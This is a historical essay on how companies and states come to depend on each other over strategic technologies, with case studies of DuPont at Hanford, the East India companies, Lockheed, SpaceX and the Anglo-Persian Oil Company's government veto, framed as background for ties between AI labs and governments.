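# What history shows when private firms and states merge interests in strategic technology

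## What it means for a company and a state to merge interests

Since about 1600, governments have repeatedly let private companies exercise part of their power. Companies have governed colonies, run radio networks, pumped oil for navies and made plutonium for atomic bombs, and many of them influenced the policies they were serving. Similar ties are now forming around artificial intelligence. Frontier AI labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, sell to armed forces and intelligence agencies. These relationships can deteriorate, as one did in 2026, when Anthropic, one of those labs, and the Pentagon faced each other in court. Past mergers of company and state interests may help show where such ties tend to lead and whether a society can end one that goes wrong.

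A technology is strategic if a government believes its security, or its standing among rival states, depends on it, whether or not the belief is correct. In 1942 American officials pursued four untried methods of making bomb material at the same time, largely because they feared that Germany would build a bomb first. The fear proved mostly groundless, but that did not slow the spending.

Fusion is a relationship in which a company and a state each rely on the other for something they cannot soon replace, so neither can easily act against the other. The reliance has to be mutual, because a company that does not rely on the state can walk away, and one that the state does not rely on is a supplier with one big customer. Fusion can be identified by asking what each side would lose if the other left next month and how long a replacement would take. It also helps to know whether either side has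 sued, fined or refused the other during the relationship.

A company whose interests have merged with a state's both carries out state policy and shapes it. It shapes policy through its advice, through information that only it holds, or because officials cannot do without it. Each role strengthens the other, since the people who execute a policy usually know more about what is feasible than the officials who ordered it.

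Singh and Reuel (2025), in *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*, make a similar argument about AI companies. They object to treating states and technology firms as rivals in a tug of war, and sort their dealings into four modes. A state can strengthen a company (subsidies, priority access to chips) or weaken it (antitrust suits, export controls), and a company can strengthen a state (surveillance and military systems) or weaken it (threatening to relocate if regulators press too hard). The same state and company can do all four in one year. This scheme classifies single acts, whereas fusion is a condition that builds up over many such acts, when neither side can weaken the other without doing too much harm to itself.

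### Kinds of tie, from loose to close

Companies and states can bind themselves together in at least seven ways. In rough order of closeness:

1. Ordinary purchase: an army buys lorries that any of several makers could supply.
2. Sole supply: for about a decade from 2006, the US Air Force relied on one company, United Launch Alliance, to launch its large satellites.
3. Shared secrets: Lockheed's engineers held security clearances to build stealth aircraft whose existence the government denied the public.
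4. Exchange of staff: during the Second World War the chemical company DuPont lent engineers to the secret reactor laboratory at the University of Chicago.
5. State shares or board seats: the US Treasury held most of General Motors' stock after the carmaker's bankruptcy in 2009.
6. Delegated public powers: the British East India Company, as Singh and Reuel note, kept a private army and collected taxes.
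7. State ownership: the US Navy made gunpowder in its own factory at Indian Head, Maryland, with its own staff.

The order shows how close the ties are, but it is a poor guide to how fully interests have merged. A treasury can sell its shares in a carmaker within a few years, while a ministry that has bought the same software for two decades may find that no other program can read its files. One tie can also lead to another. A sole supplier soon needs security clearances for its staff, and the obvious people to hire are those who already have them.

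### What sets fusion apart

A large procurement contract does not by itself merge a firm's interests with the state's. A ministry may spend billions a year with one firm and still switch to another at the next tender. Lobbyists press for policy from outside, including for many industries the state could do without, whereas a firm that shapes policy from within gains its influence by doing the state's work.

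Regulation can place officials at a company's sites without merging the company's interests with the state's. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations resident inspectors at power reactors and can still order a reactor to shut. If a government could no longer accept the consequences of a shutdown, the relationship would have changed even if the rules had not. Under full nationalisation, the company is formally no longer a separate party, because the state owns it and may command it, although the state may still depend on what the old staff know.

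Soft nationalisation, which people easily confuse with fusion, is when a government increases its control over a company through rules, contracts and pressure, without taking ownership. Writers on AI policy took up the term in 2024 to dispute a popular forecast that Washington would gather the AI labs into a single government-run "Manhattan Project". They argued that as AI comes to matter for weapons and cyberattacks, the US government will want more say over who builds and uses it, but that buying out the labs would be a bad way to get it. Several labs belong to companies worth more than a trillion dollars, their research is tied to the parent companies' other products, and American officials tend to credit private competition for the country's lead.

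Measures short of nationalisation would usually be enough. The government could post permanent liaisons inside the labs, require clearances for researchers, or demand approval before large training runs, the long computations that produce a model. It could also ration computing power, classify research, appoint directors, or hold a "golden share", which carries a veto over major decisions. On this account, officials would add such measures one at a time in response to new alarms, until the line between regulation and nationalisation was unclear.

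That account describes government behaviour well, but it includes forms of involvement that are too minor. If a reporting duty or a one-off contract counts, most industries in rich countries are already softly nationalised. The term is useful only where officials gain a say in decisions that a company would otherwise make alone, such as whom to hire and what to build.

Soft nationalisation also covers only one direction of influence, which is what the state can make the company do. A government could increase its control over a lab while keeping other suppliers ready, without their interests merging. If it instead increased its control while building the lab's models into its own offices and weapons, it would have authority over the company in principle but depend on it too heavily to oppose it.

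### A hard case: DuPont at Hanford

The Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, is an awkward test for this definition because one of its ties to a company looks like a merger of interests in almost every respect. In autumn 1942 General Leslie Groves, who ran the project for the US Army, wanted DuPont to make plutonium, a metal that can fuel a bomb and that forms when uranium sits in a working reactor. Nobody had yet run a reactor. According to the Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project* (2010), Groves appealed to the managers' patriotism, and they resisted but did not refuse, telling him that mass production by 1945 was possible but unlikely.

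DuPont took the job on odd terms, which the US government published in 1945 in its official account, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*. The company insisted on working without profit or patent rights. The government paid all costs plus a fixed fee of one dollar, and DuPont had to return any overhead allowance it did not spend. In exchange, DuPont asked for the fullest possible protection against losses, since nobody could predict the hazards. Groves wrote in his memoir, quoted in Isegoria's blog post *Ever-present in our thinking was the sad example of the luminous watch-dial*, that DuPont had wanted no fee at all and that the dollar was included "for purely legal reasons". President Roosevelt initialled a letter on the government's responsibility for the dangers. Time reported in its 1950 article *How to Make a Buck* that the government had only just paid the dollar.

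Under two more provisions that mattered later, the government owned everything the works produced, including waste, and DuPont could leave nine months after the war ended.

For about two years the government relied on DuPont for work it could not have gotten elsewhere in time. The company built three reactors at Hanford, in Washington state, and had all of them running by February 1945. The first one stalled in late 1944 because xenon, a by-product, was absorbing the neutrons that keep the reaction going. Operators brought it to full power by loading extra fuel channels, which DuPont's engineers had included as a safety margin against the advice of Chicago scientists who thought such caution only caused delay.

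DuPont also had some influence on the bomb project. Three of its representatives sat on the four-man committee that toured the laboratories in November 1942 and ranked the competing routes to a bomb. Officials followed much of the committee's advice and bargained over the rest. DuPont also chose water cooling over helium, the Chicago laboratory's first choice. But these were mostly engineering decisions, and throughout the war the company kept to making plutonium and even discouraged other uses of the reactors.

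DuPont then left Hanford. Groves had asked it to stay, and the Secretary of War backed him, but the company's president, Walter Carpenter, held to the contract. Groves extended the expiring contracts at every other major site, as the Department of Energy's *Postscript* recounts, and gave Hanford to General Electric, which took over by September 1946. The handover went smoothly because the government already owned the reactors and many engineers kept their posts under the new employer. But in 1947 scientific advisers to the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that inherited the bomb works, doubted that General Electric could manage the construction still to come. Output had also fallen, though mainly because the reactors' graphite cores were swelling, a fault that appeared before DuPont left. By the end of 1948 Hanford was ahead of its production schedule.

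The state had shown that it could act against its contractor. On 6 January 1944, with Hanford under construction, the Justice Department began an antitrust case against DuPont, the British firm Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI) and others for dividing world markets in chemicals, sporting arms and ammunition, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order*. *Iniquitous Charges*, a newspaper report that week, carried a denial by ICI's head, Lord McGowan, who understood that a US assistant attorney general had accused both companies of frustrating the Allied war effort. Carpenter, who had accepted the Hanford job, was himself a defendant. The case did not go to trial until 1950, and Ryan gave the court's decision in *United States v. Imperial Chemical Industries, Limited, et al* (1951). The suit is therefore good evidence that the government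 could take DuPont to court in wartime, but weaker evidence that it could have completed the case then. The final judgment of July 1952 is stronger evidence of the state's power over DuPont, because it forced the company to license patents to competitors and end its joint holdings with ICI in Canada, Argentina and Brazil while it was again building a plutonium plant for the government.

DuPont and the state were closely tied, but their interests did not merge, mostly because DuPont wanted nothing from the arrangement. Hanford brought the company no profit and no patents, and DuPont's ordinary chemical business did not need the bomb. The state depended on DuPont for a while, but it owned what DuPont would leave behind, and another large firm could take over. The contract set DuPont's departure date from the start, when the company had the bargaining power to insist on it.

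General Electric took over the same plant, Hanford, with different aims. It wanted a future in atomic power, and as part of the deal the government agreed to pay for a laboratory for that work near the company's home plant in Schenectady, New York. General Electric also reserved the right to leave if new legislation proved unacceptable, yet it stayed at Hanford in some capacity until 1968. A company that gains something it values from such a deal has a reason to stay and to care about the state's later decisions.

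DuPont, still stung by accusations of profiteering in the First World War, had vowed to stay out of the bomb business in peacetime, according to another text of the Energy Department's history, *The Manhattan Project*. But in October 1950 it agreed to build and run the Savannah River plant in South Carolina, which made plutonium and tritium for nuclear weapons, again for a fee of one dollar. It renewed that contract every five years for 38 years, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Wants $75 Million in Severance for 6,500 Who Aren’t Losing Jobs* (1988). The arrangement came closer to a merger of interests on the government's side, because DuPont's expertise was unique in 1950 and the arsenal needed a constant supply of tritium, which decays by more than five per cent a year. DuPont remained free to leave. It gave notice in 1987, citing among its reasons the government's retreat from full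 protection against liability, and left in 1989, according to the Savannah River Site's own timeline. Westinghouse arranged to take on nearly all of the 6,500 workers, though there was a dispute over who should pay their severance.

Some of the evidence for DuPont's reluctance comes from DuPont itself. The *1943 Memorandum for the Construction of Hanford*, an account agreed between the company and the government, emphasizes the firm's unwillingness, and DuPont later sent Groves corrections to his draft history of the project. A company afraid of being called a "merchant of death" had good reason to leave a record of reluctance. But the judgment that the company and the state did not merge interests does not depend on this evidence, because the fee, the patents, the exit and the lawsuit are all on the public record.

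### Which cases can answer the question

Hanford is usable as a test because its contracts, court papers and official histories survive. Many livelier stories lack such records, so they can't serve as tests. Useful cases must also involve a strategic technology or a forerunner of one, from armed merchant ships to radio, oil, telephones, chemicals and nuclear energy, because a government treats a firm differently once it believes national security is at stake. Some of the cases must have ended well, because a collection of scandals alone would suggest that close ties between firms and states always lead to scandal, and it would not show which terms kept other ties harmless.

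Even a careful selection of cases is biased toward companies that did damage. Most of the records come from lawsuits and parliamentary inquiries, which tend to follow trouble, so companies that served a state quietly and then left are harder to find in the archives.

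## How states come to depend on one company

The more harm a company's withdrawal would do to a state, and the longer that harm would last, the more the state depends on the company. This dependence can be estimated from the company's share of supply, the time it would take to replace the company, and what would stop in the meantime.

A company's share of supply measures a state's dependence on it only after subtracting what other suppliers could take over at once. Suppose a firm that provides a share *s* of what the state needs stops supplying it. If rivals can immediately cover a fraction *c* of the gap, and replacements for the rest arrive at a steady pace over *T* years, the state loses *s* × (1 − *c*) of its supply on the first day and *s* × (1 − *c*) × *T* ÷ 2 years' worth over the whole period. If the firm provides 90 per cent of supply, rivals can cover a third of the gap and full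 replacement takes three years, the state loses about eleven months' supply. How much that loss matters also depends on whether the firm supplies, for example, weather satellites or ammunition.

Judging by the Hanford plutonium plant, how long a state would need to replace a company often matters more than the company's share of production. DuPont handled all large-scale plutonium production in both early 1945 and 1946. Its withdrawal in early 1945 would have stopped the plutonium bomb, but when it left in 1946 little stopped, because General Electric could take over a working plant.

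This estimate measures how much damage a threat to leave could do, but a company can have influence without making threats. Susan Strange, a British scholar of international political economy, distinguished relational power, the ability to make others act against their preferences, from structural power, the ability to shape the framework in which others have to act. She identified security, production, finance and knowledge as the four sources of structural power. A launch company uses relational power when it refuses to fly a satellite. If ministries design their satellites to fit its rocket and plan their budgets around its prices, it has structural power and may never need to refuse anything. Structural power is therefore harder to test, because it leaves few refusals on record.

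*Outsourcing the final frontier* (Marcuzzi and Terzi, 2026) uses Strange's distinction to compare SpaceX with the East India companies of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. For much of its history, the English company, the best documented of these, was more dependent on the state than the reverse.

### The English East India Company to 1773

Queen Elizabeth I chartered the East India Company on 31 December 1600. The charter gave it a fifteen-year monopoly on English trade between the Cape of Good Hope and the Straits of Magellan, and the power to make by-laws and enforce them by fines and imprisonment (Ilbert, *The Government of India*, 1922). The Crown could end the grant on two years' notice if the trade did not profit the realm.

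Marcuzzi and Terzi write that the charter of 1600 also let the company make treaties, govern territory and wage war, and Dalrymple (2015) traces the right to wage war to the same charter. Ilbert finds no such right until Charles II's charter of 1661, which allowed war only against non-Christian peoples. Commentary in an online extract, *Charter of the East India Company*, agrees that the Dutch company had explicit powers of war and diplomacy that its English rival lacked. The date matters because it shows that the Crown handed over its powers gradually. It added the right to coin money at Bombay in 1677 and a general power to raise troops in 1683, while keeping the final say over peace and war.

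Meanwhile, kings treated the East India Company as a source of cash. *The East Indian Monopoly and the Transition from Limited Access in England* (Bogart, 2017) describes how James I and Charles I licensed competitors in breach of the company's monopoly. In 1641 Charles I also took its stock of pepper, worth £63,283, as a forced loan, and the company never recovered about half of the money. Later governments borrowed from it too, and after the monarchy returned in 1660, the new regime cancelled the company's loans to the republic.

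The company paid for protection in other ways. In spring 1695 the House of Commons investigated allegations that it had spent more than £200,000 to influence the king and members of Parliament. Marcuzzi and Terzi date the revelations to 1693 and add that the company used its own shares to buy politicians, but *The Corporation That Changed the World* (Robins, 2012) also dates the first parliamentary investigation to 1695. The spending did not save the monopoly. In 1697, when William III needed money for a war with France, the company offered to lend £500,000 at 4 per cent, and a rival syndicate offered £2 million at 8 per cent. The state could still replace its East India company then, and Parliament gave the syndicate the exclusive right to the trade, allowing the old company only a few more years.

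The two East India companies merged in 1709 on terms that made the united company much harder to replace. It lent the government £1.2 million without interest, which raised the government's debt to the company to £3.2 million. Parliament could not end the monopoly until about 1726, and then only by giving three years' notice and repaying the debt. In 1744 the company lent another £1 million, enough to cover about a tenth of the wartime deficit, and Parliament extended the monopoly to at least 1780.

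By the Seven Years' War (1756–63) the government no longer needed the East India Company's loans, since it could sell the public perpetual annuities that paid 3 per cent. The state's dependence on the company might then have faded, but the company's army won control of Bengal, and in 1765 the Mughal emperor granted the company the *diwani*, the right to collect the taxes of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa. By 1770, on Bogart's figures, duties on the company's trade made up about 30 per cent of British customs revenue and 7.5 per cent of all government revenue. The company also paid £400,000 a year to keep its Indian territory, equal to another 3 or 4 per cent of government revenue.

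The East India Company's annual payment to the British state came out of a quarrel over who owned the company's conquests in India. William Pitt the Elder, then leading the government, wanted an open parliamentary inquiry and thought that sovereignty in India belonged to the Crown. *The East India Company and Parliament's "Fateful Decision" of 1767* (Neill, 2019) recounts how Pitt fell ill and Charles Townshend, the finance minister, struck a private bargain with the company's directors. The company kept its territory and revenues in exchange for the annual payment and a limit on dividends. Parliament set no conditions on how the company governed Bengal.

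Many of the members who accepted this had money at stake. The often repeated claim that nearly a quarter of them held company stock refers to this dispute. Marcuzzi and Terzi link it to the bribery scandal of the 1690s, but Dalrymple, whose later book they cite, links it to the vote on whether the *diwani* belonged to the company or the Crown, which cannot have happened before August 1765. Neill's higher figure, up to a third, is based on a post on the political blog Daily Kos, so the lower figure is safer.

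Ministers had assumed that the company was rich, which Ilbert calls "entirely false". Its employees were making fortunes, but the company owed more than £6 million and maintained an army of about 30,000 men. A war in southern India went badly. Robins puts deaths from the Bengal famine of 1770 at between one and ten million. The directors nevertheless kept paying dividends of 12 per cent or more.

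In July 1772 the East India Company's directors were £1,293,000 short of the payments due over the next three months. According to Dalrymple, they asked the Bank of England for £400,000 and two weeks later for £300,000 more, but the Bank raised only £200,000. In August they asked the government for a further £1 million. Dalrymple blames the company's troubles for a wave of bank failures across Europe, while Marcuzzi and Terzi describe a general banking crisis that made lenders wary of the company. Marcuzzi and Terzi's account fits the order of events better, because the London banker Alexander Fordyce set off the panic by fleeing his creditors in June, a month before the directors admitted the shortfall.

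Britain depended on the East India Company for its trade with Asia, all of which the company carried by law, and for control of Bengal, which the company held with its own soldiers. The Crown had no officials there ready to take over the tax collection. It could have taken over the company's staff, who could have changed employer as the Hanford engineers later did, but this would have taken time, and there was a real danger of a French attack in the meantime. Thomas Pownall, a former colonial governor, wrote in 1781 that the company's collapse would mean "the ruin of the whole edifice of the British Empire".

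The crisis forced the government to intervene, as UK Parliament's *Parliament and the East India Company* describes, but Lord North, the prime minister, also used the company's need to get what Pitt had failed to get in 1767. In 1773 Parliament lent the company £1.4 million at 4 per cent and suspended the annual payment. In return it capped dividends at 6 per cent until the company had repaid the loan, and required it to submit accounts to the Treasury every half-year. A second law gave the government its first direct say in how the company ruled India, and later acts dismantled the company. The company repaid the loan in 1777. Because it had depended on credit, ministers could dictate terms for a few months, although they could not let it fail.

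### The Dutch company and Dutch diplomacy

The Dutch East India Company (VOC), founded in 1602, had powers of war and diplomacy that the English company lacked at first. Marcuzzi and Terzi, drawing on earlier historians, give two examples of the VOC working against its own government. It tried to undermine Dutch efforts to reconcile with Portugal, whose trading posts in Asia it wanted. And after its officials executed employees of the English company at Ambon, in present-day Indonesia, in 1623, it resisted a settlement for decades, although England and the Dutch Republic had common enemies in Europe. England obtained compensation of £85,000 only in 1654, after a war. Ilbert notes that Oliver Cromwell promptly borrowed £59,000 of it for the state while the merchants argued over how to divide it.

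Dependence may not explain this defiance. Dutch political and merchant families intermarried and shared interests, so some of the officials whom the company defied probably sympathised with it. Distance also mattered, because a letter took more than half a year to reach Java. Marcuzzi and Terzi point out that chartered companies let a state project power cheaply and deny responsibility, which suggests that a government might complain in public about conduct that suited it. Still, the examples show that a company with its own army could block a peace that its government was trying to make.

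### Lockheed's rescue in 1971

Governments also rescue companies they could replace. In 1971 Lockheed, the largest American defence contractor, was running out of cash. It had lost heavily on military contracts, and in February Rolls-Royce, the sole maker of engines for its new L-1011 airliner, went bankrupt. That August Congress authorised the government to guarantee up to $250 million of bank loans to large firms in trouble. The bill was written for Lockheed and passed the House by three votes and the Senate by one. Lockheed repaid the loans by 1977, and the government collected fees and never had to pay out on the guarantee.

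Lockheed had strong competitors. McDonnell Douglas was selling a very similar airliner, the DC-10, and several American firms could build military aircraft. Officials could approve a loan guarantee if they found that the borrower's failure would seriously harm the economy or employment of the country or a region, even without any harm to defence. Lockheed made some things that the Pentagon could not quickly buy elsewhere, notably the Navy's submarine-launched missiles. But a bankruptcy court could probably have kept that production going under new management, which is why opponents of the bill thought the rescue unnecessary.

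A bailout is therefore weak evidence that a state depends on a company. Lockheed's workers, bankers and airline customers would have suffered if it had failed, and they had votes and lobbyists to press for a rescue. By the three-part estimate, the government itself depended on Lockheed only modestly, since other firms could have supplied most of what it bought. The East India Company also had shareholders in Parliament who lobbied for it, but no other British organisation could have done its job in Bengal that year.

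### SpaceX and the companies of the age of sail

SpaceX comes closer to the East India Company's position than Lockheed ever did. Marcuzzi, of Italy's Centre for Higher Defence Studies, and Terzi, of the University of Cambridge, calculate that SpaceX's share of the mass launched into orbit worldwide rose from below 10 per cent in 2014 to close to 80 per cent in 2025. Its share among American launchers was 94 per cent. According to *Global Orbital Space Launches*, by the consultancy BryceTech, SpaceX launched 85 per cent of all spacecraft in 2025.

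SpaceX reached this position by landing its boosters and flying them again. Reuse saves money only if a company launches often, and customers didn't need enough launches, so SpaceX created its own demand with Starlink, a network of thousands of satellites that provides internet access. More launches lowered the cost of each one, which let Starlink grow, and Starlink's profits, about $4.4 billion in 2025, paid for further development.

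Marcuzzi and Terzi see five parallels between SpaceX and the chartered companies. SpaceX serves both commerce and state policy. It operates where law is weak, because the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 reserves space for the benefit of all but has no means of enforcement. It has a near-monopoly, though through falling costs rather than a royal grant. Its private business is hard to separate from public functions such as military communications. Finally, the contest between the United States and China gives its government reason to protect it, as the contest for Asian trade did for the chartered companies.

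They concede that nobody lives in space, so the conquest and taxation that came to define the East India Company have no counterpart there. In their view, this changes what companies do at the frontier but not how they gain power. The concession may weaken their argument more than they acknowledge. Britain could replace its East India company in 1698, when it was a trader and lender, but not easily in 1772, when it governed Bengal. Conquest made most of that difference. SpaceX governs no one, and the nearest thing it has to territory is its fleet of nearly 10,000 satellites, which occupy orbits and radio frequencies that a later entrant would need.

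The comparison of market shares also needs care, because the historical figures are each company's share of European shipping round the Cape. They show how the Dutch fared against the English or the Portuguese, but not how far a government relied on its own company.

SpaceX's 94 per cent share of the mass that American rockets put into orbit overstates dependence on the company, because much of what it launches is its own. Starlink accounted for 72 per cent of SpaceX's launches in 2025. If it accounted for the same share of the mass, SpaceX still carried about four-fifths of everything else that American rockets put into orbit. Starlink flights carry heavy loads, however, so its share of the mass may be higher. If it was 85 per cent, SpaceX carried about 70 per cent of the rest. In either case, other American companies could immediately take over only part of the work.

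How long the government would need to replace SpaceX depends on what it wants to replace. Marcuzzi and Terzi cite a judgement that SpaceX is about ten years ahead of its competitors, and the record of reuse supports it. SpaceX first landed a Falcon 9 booster in December 2015, and Blue Origin first recovered a booster from an orbital rocket in November 2025. Matching SpaceX's prices and pace could therefore take a decade. Launching the government's own satellites at a higher price would take less time, perhaps a few years, because United Launch Alliance and others already build suitable rockets.

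If SpaceX stopped launching, satellites already in orbit would keep working, but new military and scientific satellites would be delayed. Astronauts would also lose the only American spacecraft in regular use for reaching the International Space Station. If the company switched off Starlink, users, including soldiers in Ukraine, would lose their connections the same day.

NASA's dependence on SpaceX to reach the International Space Station became clear in June 2025. During a personal quarrel, President Trump threatened to cancel SpaceX's government contracts, and Elon Musk, its chief executive, replied that the company would decommission its Dragon capsule. According to the Bennett School of Public Policy (2026), which published the study, Terzi thinks the episode shows state power already eroding, since losing Dragon would effectively have cut the United States off from the station. That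 is slightly overstated, because NASA also gets seats on Russia's Soyuz in exchange for seats on Dragon. But without Dragon, NASA would have depended on Russia alone, at least until Boeing could fix its Starliner capsule, whose first crew had come home on a Dragon after faults in 2024.

Neither man carried out his threat. Musk withdrew his within hours, and in July the Wall Street Journal reported that officials reviewing the contracts had judged most of them too important to cut. This is close to fusion as defined earlier, since each side could hurt the other badly but not without hurting itself. The balance may be shifting, because Starlink's profits make SpaceX less reliant on government money each year, though the company still needs government licences to launch and use radio frequencies.

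### Does rivalry make governments lenient?

Marcuzzi and Terzi's central claim is that a government in a race with another state will not restrain its own champion, and so acts only after a crisis. The British record supports this only in part, because rivalry made the state harsher whenever it needed money from the company. The seventeenth-century kings licensed competitors to their own company while it was struggling against the Dutch. Parliament gave the company's monopoly to another syndicate in 1698 because a war with France had emptied the treasury. War was also behind the large loans of 1709 and 1744.

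The claim fits better once the East India Company had an army that the state needed. In 1781, with Britain at war with France, Lord North wanted a £2 million loan in return for renewing the company's privileges. He settled for a single payment of £400,000, and the company did not pay all of it. Bogart attributes this to the company's defence of India against the French and to its friends in Parliament, who could join the opposition. The regulation of 1773, by contrast, came in a decade of peace with France. But the lenient bargain of 1767 came during the same peace, and Townshend's private dealing and MPs' shareholdings explain it more than rivalry with France does.

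The antitrust suit against DuPont is a partial counterexample. It was brought during a war, a far more dangerous contest, but did not go to trial until long after the war ended.

On this evidence, rivalry between states protects a company when only that company can supply what a state needs to compete. SpaceX is now in that position, so Marcuzzi and Terzi's warning probably applies to it. But officials can still look for alternatives during a race. NASA began paying for new commercial spacecraft in 2006, partly to widen its choice of suppliers, and SpaceX was one of the small firms it backed.

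### Can innovation unseat the incumbent?

That programme is also relevant to the main objection to worrying about dominant firms, that a better technology will eventually displace them. United Launch Alliance lost its monopoly on launching the Air Force's large satellites to SpaceX, which was a marginal firm when the arrangement began. The Portuguese likewise lost their dominance of the Cape route to the Dutch, who then lost it to the English. Marcuzzi and Terzi acknowledge such shifts but reply that ten years of dominance is long enough for a company's practices to become rules, as happened with the East India companies' legal and trading arrangements, many of which outlasted the companies.

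In the launch industry, innovation displaced a sole supplier in about ten years, but the government ended up relying on one company again, now for far more launches. NASA contracts kept the newcomer in business, and in 2014 it sued the Air Force for the right to compete. An English merchant in 1750 could not challenge the East India Company in the same way, because trading with Asia on his own account was illegal. Innovation threatens an incumbent most when the state, as the largest customer, keeps some of its business open to challengers.

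Many of the satellite companies that compete with Starlink also need SpaceX's rockets, and must buy launches from it or wait for another rocket. Starlink's share of Falcon 9 flights rose from 54 per cent in 2020 to about 79 per cent in the first seven months of 2026, according to Reuters' *SpaceX's satellite ambitions squeeze out rivals reliant on its rockets* (2026).

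## What government shares and board seats control

A government that depends on a company can try to protect itself by buying part of the company or putting an official on its board. People who propose government stakes in AI labs hope for similar protection. Whether it works depends on ownership, the right to control and the use of control, which people often treat as one thing. Ownership is a claim on a company's profits and usually brings votes at shareholders' meetings. The right to control is a legal power to decide or forbid something. It can come from a majority of votes or from a veto written into the company's rules. Officials use control only when they give an instruction or block a decision.

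A government can own a company without directing how it is run. The US Treasury held most of General Motors' stock after 2009 but left the car business to the managers. A government can also hold a veto with almost no ownership, as with a golden share. Even without shares or a veto, it can get its way if managers want to sell to it or fear its regulators. Government influence is therefore hard to trace, because a company may drop a plan that it expects officials to dislike, and the board minutes will then show no veto.

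### Anglo-Persian Oil and the Admiralty

In 1901 the shah of Iran gave William Knox D'Arcy, a British financier, a sixty-year exclusive right to look for oil in most of the country. D'Arcy paid £20,000 in cash and £20,000 in shares, and promised Iran 16 per cent of annual profits. His company struck a rich well in 1908, and the next year the new Anglo-Persian Oil Company, which later became BP, took over the concession, according to Encyclopaedia Iranica's *Anglo-Persian Oil Company*.

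The Admiralty, which ran the Royal Navy, influenced Anglo-Persian before the state owned any of it. Winston Churchill, the navy's minister in 1914, credited a former chairman of the Admiralty's oil committee with persuading Lord Strathcona, a rich financier, to chair the company and keep it British.

By 1914 the navy had warships that could burn only oil, and it was paying more than twice as much for oil as it had a few years before. Two groups, Standard Oil and Royal Dutch Shell, dominated the market. Churchill explained the government's reasoning to MPs on 17 June, in a speech printed in Hansard's *House of Commons* (1914), the official record of debates. Officials had at first wanted only a long supply contract with Anglo-Persian. But such a contract would make the company much more valuable, and they expected Shell to absorb it if the state did nothing. Churchill argued that since the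 state was bound to enrich the company, it might as well own it.

The purchase cost £2.2 million, which The Spectator (1914) broke down into £2 million in ordinary shares, £1,000 in preference shares and £199,000 in debentures (loans to the company). The debenture money went to repay earlier loans, and the rest was for new pipelines, storage and other works. None of it bought out existing shareholders. The state ended up with 53 per cent of the shares, according to Encyclopaedia Iranica.

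A separate contract covered the navy's fuel, and the government kept its quantities and prices secret, so MPs voted on the shares without knowing what the navy would pay for the oil. Churchill told them only that the contract would meet less than half of the navy's needs and that the price would move with the company's profits. According to Encyclopaedia Iranica, the contract ran for thirty years at substantially reduced prices, although Churchill had said the original negotiations aimed for twenty years.

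Churchill was not very worried about the price, because he thought the Treasury would recover in profits whatever the Admiralty lost by overpaying. But with 53 per cent of the shares, the state could expect at most 53 pence back in dividends from each extra pound the navy paid, and the private shareholders would get the rest.

Churchill had a better argument about dependence. The navy held enough oil in reserve for many months of war and bought from several other sources, so losing the Persian field would mainly have raised its bills. Partly owning a supplier also gave it bargaining power, since it could draw more oil from Persia if Shell charged too much. On his account, the state depended little on Anglo-Persian in 1914 and bought the shares largely to depend less on Shell.

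### A veto and a promise not to use it

Churchill told MPs that the money bought "control, so far as Admiralty interests require". The company's amended rules gave the government two directors, and either could block any resolution of the board or its committees. The other directors could appeal, but only to the Treasury and the Admiralty, which the government's directors represented.

The Treasury narrowed this power on the day it concluded the agreement. On 20 May 1914 Sir John Bradbury, one of its senior officials, wrote to the company that the government would use the veto only on matters of general policy. He gave four examples:

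- company activities that affected foreign, naval or military policy;
- a sale of the business or a change in the company's status;
- new exploration and the siting of wells;
- sales of fuel oil to foreigners, and unusually long contracts with others that could endanger deliveries to the Admiralty.

Bradbury added that officials would interfere in ordinary business as little as these aims allowed, and would consider the company's finances, in which the government itself had "so large a stake". He offered this as an assurance but refused to make it binding. The state owned most of the shares and held an almost unlimited legal veto, which it had promised to use rarely. The Chancellor of the Exchequer told MPs that the two directors took instructions from the Treasury or the Admiralty, depending on the question (Hansard, 1922).

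In 1929 the prime minister, Stanley Baldwin, refused calls for the government to make Anglo-Persian lower the price of petrol. He said that British prices were no higher than those elsewhere, and he cited Bradbury's letter, which set out how far the state had limited its own power. He released the letter's text for the first time, in Hansard (1929). For fifteen years the public had known those limits only in general terms. Churchill, by then Chancellor, answered questions in the same exchange. In 1914 he had defended the purchase as protection against overcharging, but the purchase protected the navy and not motorists.

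Later governments kept to the same policy. In 1965 the Chancellor, James Callaghan, told an MP that governments had always had "very close contacts" with the company but had "never interfered formally in its affairs" (Hansard, 1965). The government's directors never used their veto while the state held shares, according to an encyclopedia entry, *British Petroleum Company Plc*. In 1974, when the state owned 48.2 per cent, a Treasury minister told MPs that the two directors reported to the Treasury, but that successive governments had chosen not to use the shares to intervene in the commercial business. An MP had also asked what the directors were to do if the interests of the public and the company conflicted, but the minister's answer gave no rule for that (Hansard, 1974).

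The veto may still have had some effect. Callaghan's word "formally" does not rule out quiet persuasion, and managers who knew that officials could block a plan had reason to consult them first. Apart from the veto, the state's majority shareholding meant that Shell could hardly take over the company without the government's agreement.

The 1973 oil crisis suggests that the British government did not have great hidden influence over BP. When Arab producers cut supplies, the prime minister, Edward Heath, asked BP's chairman, Sir Eric Drake, to favour British customers over others. By Drake's later account, he wanted the order in writing, Heath refused, and BP went on sharing the shortage among its customers. Heath could have tried to use the government's directors. But a formal order to shortchange other countries would have been an act of British foreign policy, and he was unwilling to take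 responsibility for it.

### Who steered policy in Iran

The company's history in Iran gives more support to the opposite suspicion, that Anglo-Persian's interests led British policy. During the First World War, after tribesmen encouraged by Germany attacked the pipelines, Britain raised a force called the South Persia Rifles to protect the oil. The company blamed Iran for the damage, put the cost at £614,000 and withheld royalties. The dispute was still unresolved in 1919, when Britain negotiated a treaty meant to make Iran its protectorate. Sydney Armitage-Smith, a British Treasury official who investigated the accounts, found the company at fault. In 1920 the company dropped its claim, and Iran accepted its offer of £1 million.

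In June 1932 the company told Iran that its royalties for 1931 came to £366,782. The company paid the British government nearly £1 million in income tax for the same period. Iran cancelled the concession that November, and Britain took the dispute to the world court at The Hague and then to the Council of the League of Nations. In 1933 the company and Iran agreed on a new sixty-year concession. It guaranteed Iran a minimum payment, but it extended the company's rights by more than thirty years, and Iran gave up its right to cancel.

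After the Second World War, Iranian politicians demanded better terms from the British company. Aramco, which was owned by private American companies, agreed to share its profits equally with Saudi Arabia, and this made the Iranian terms look worse. The British company was by then willing to renegotiate, but neither Iran's parliament nor its public learned this before parliament voted in March 1951 to nationalise the oil industry.

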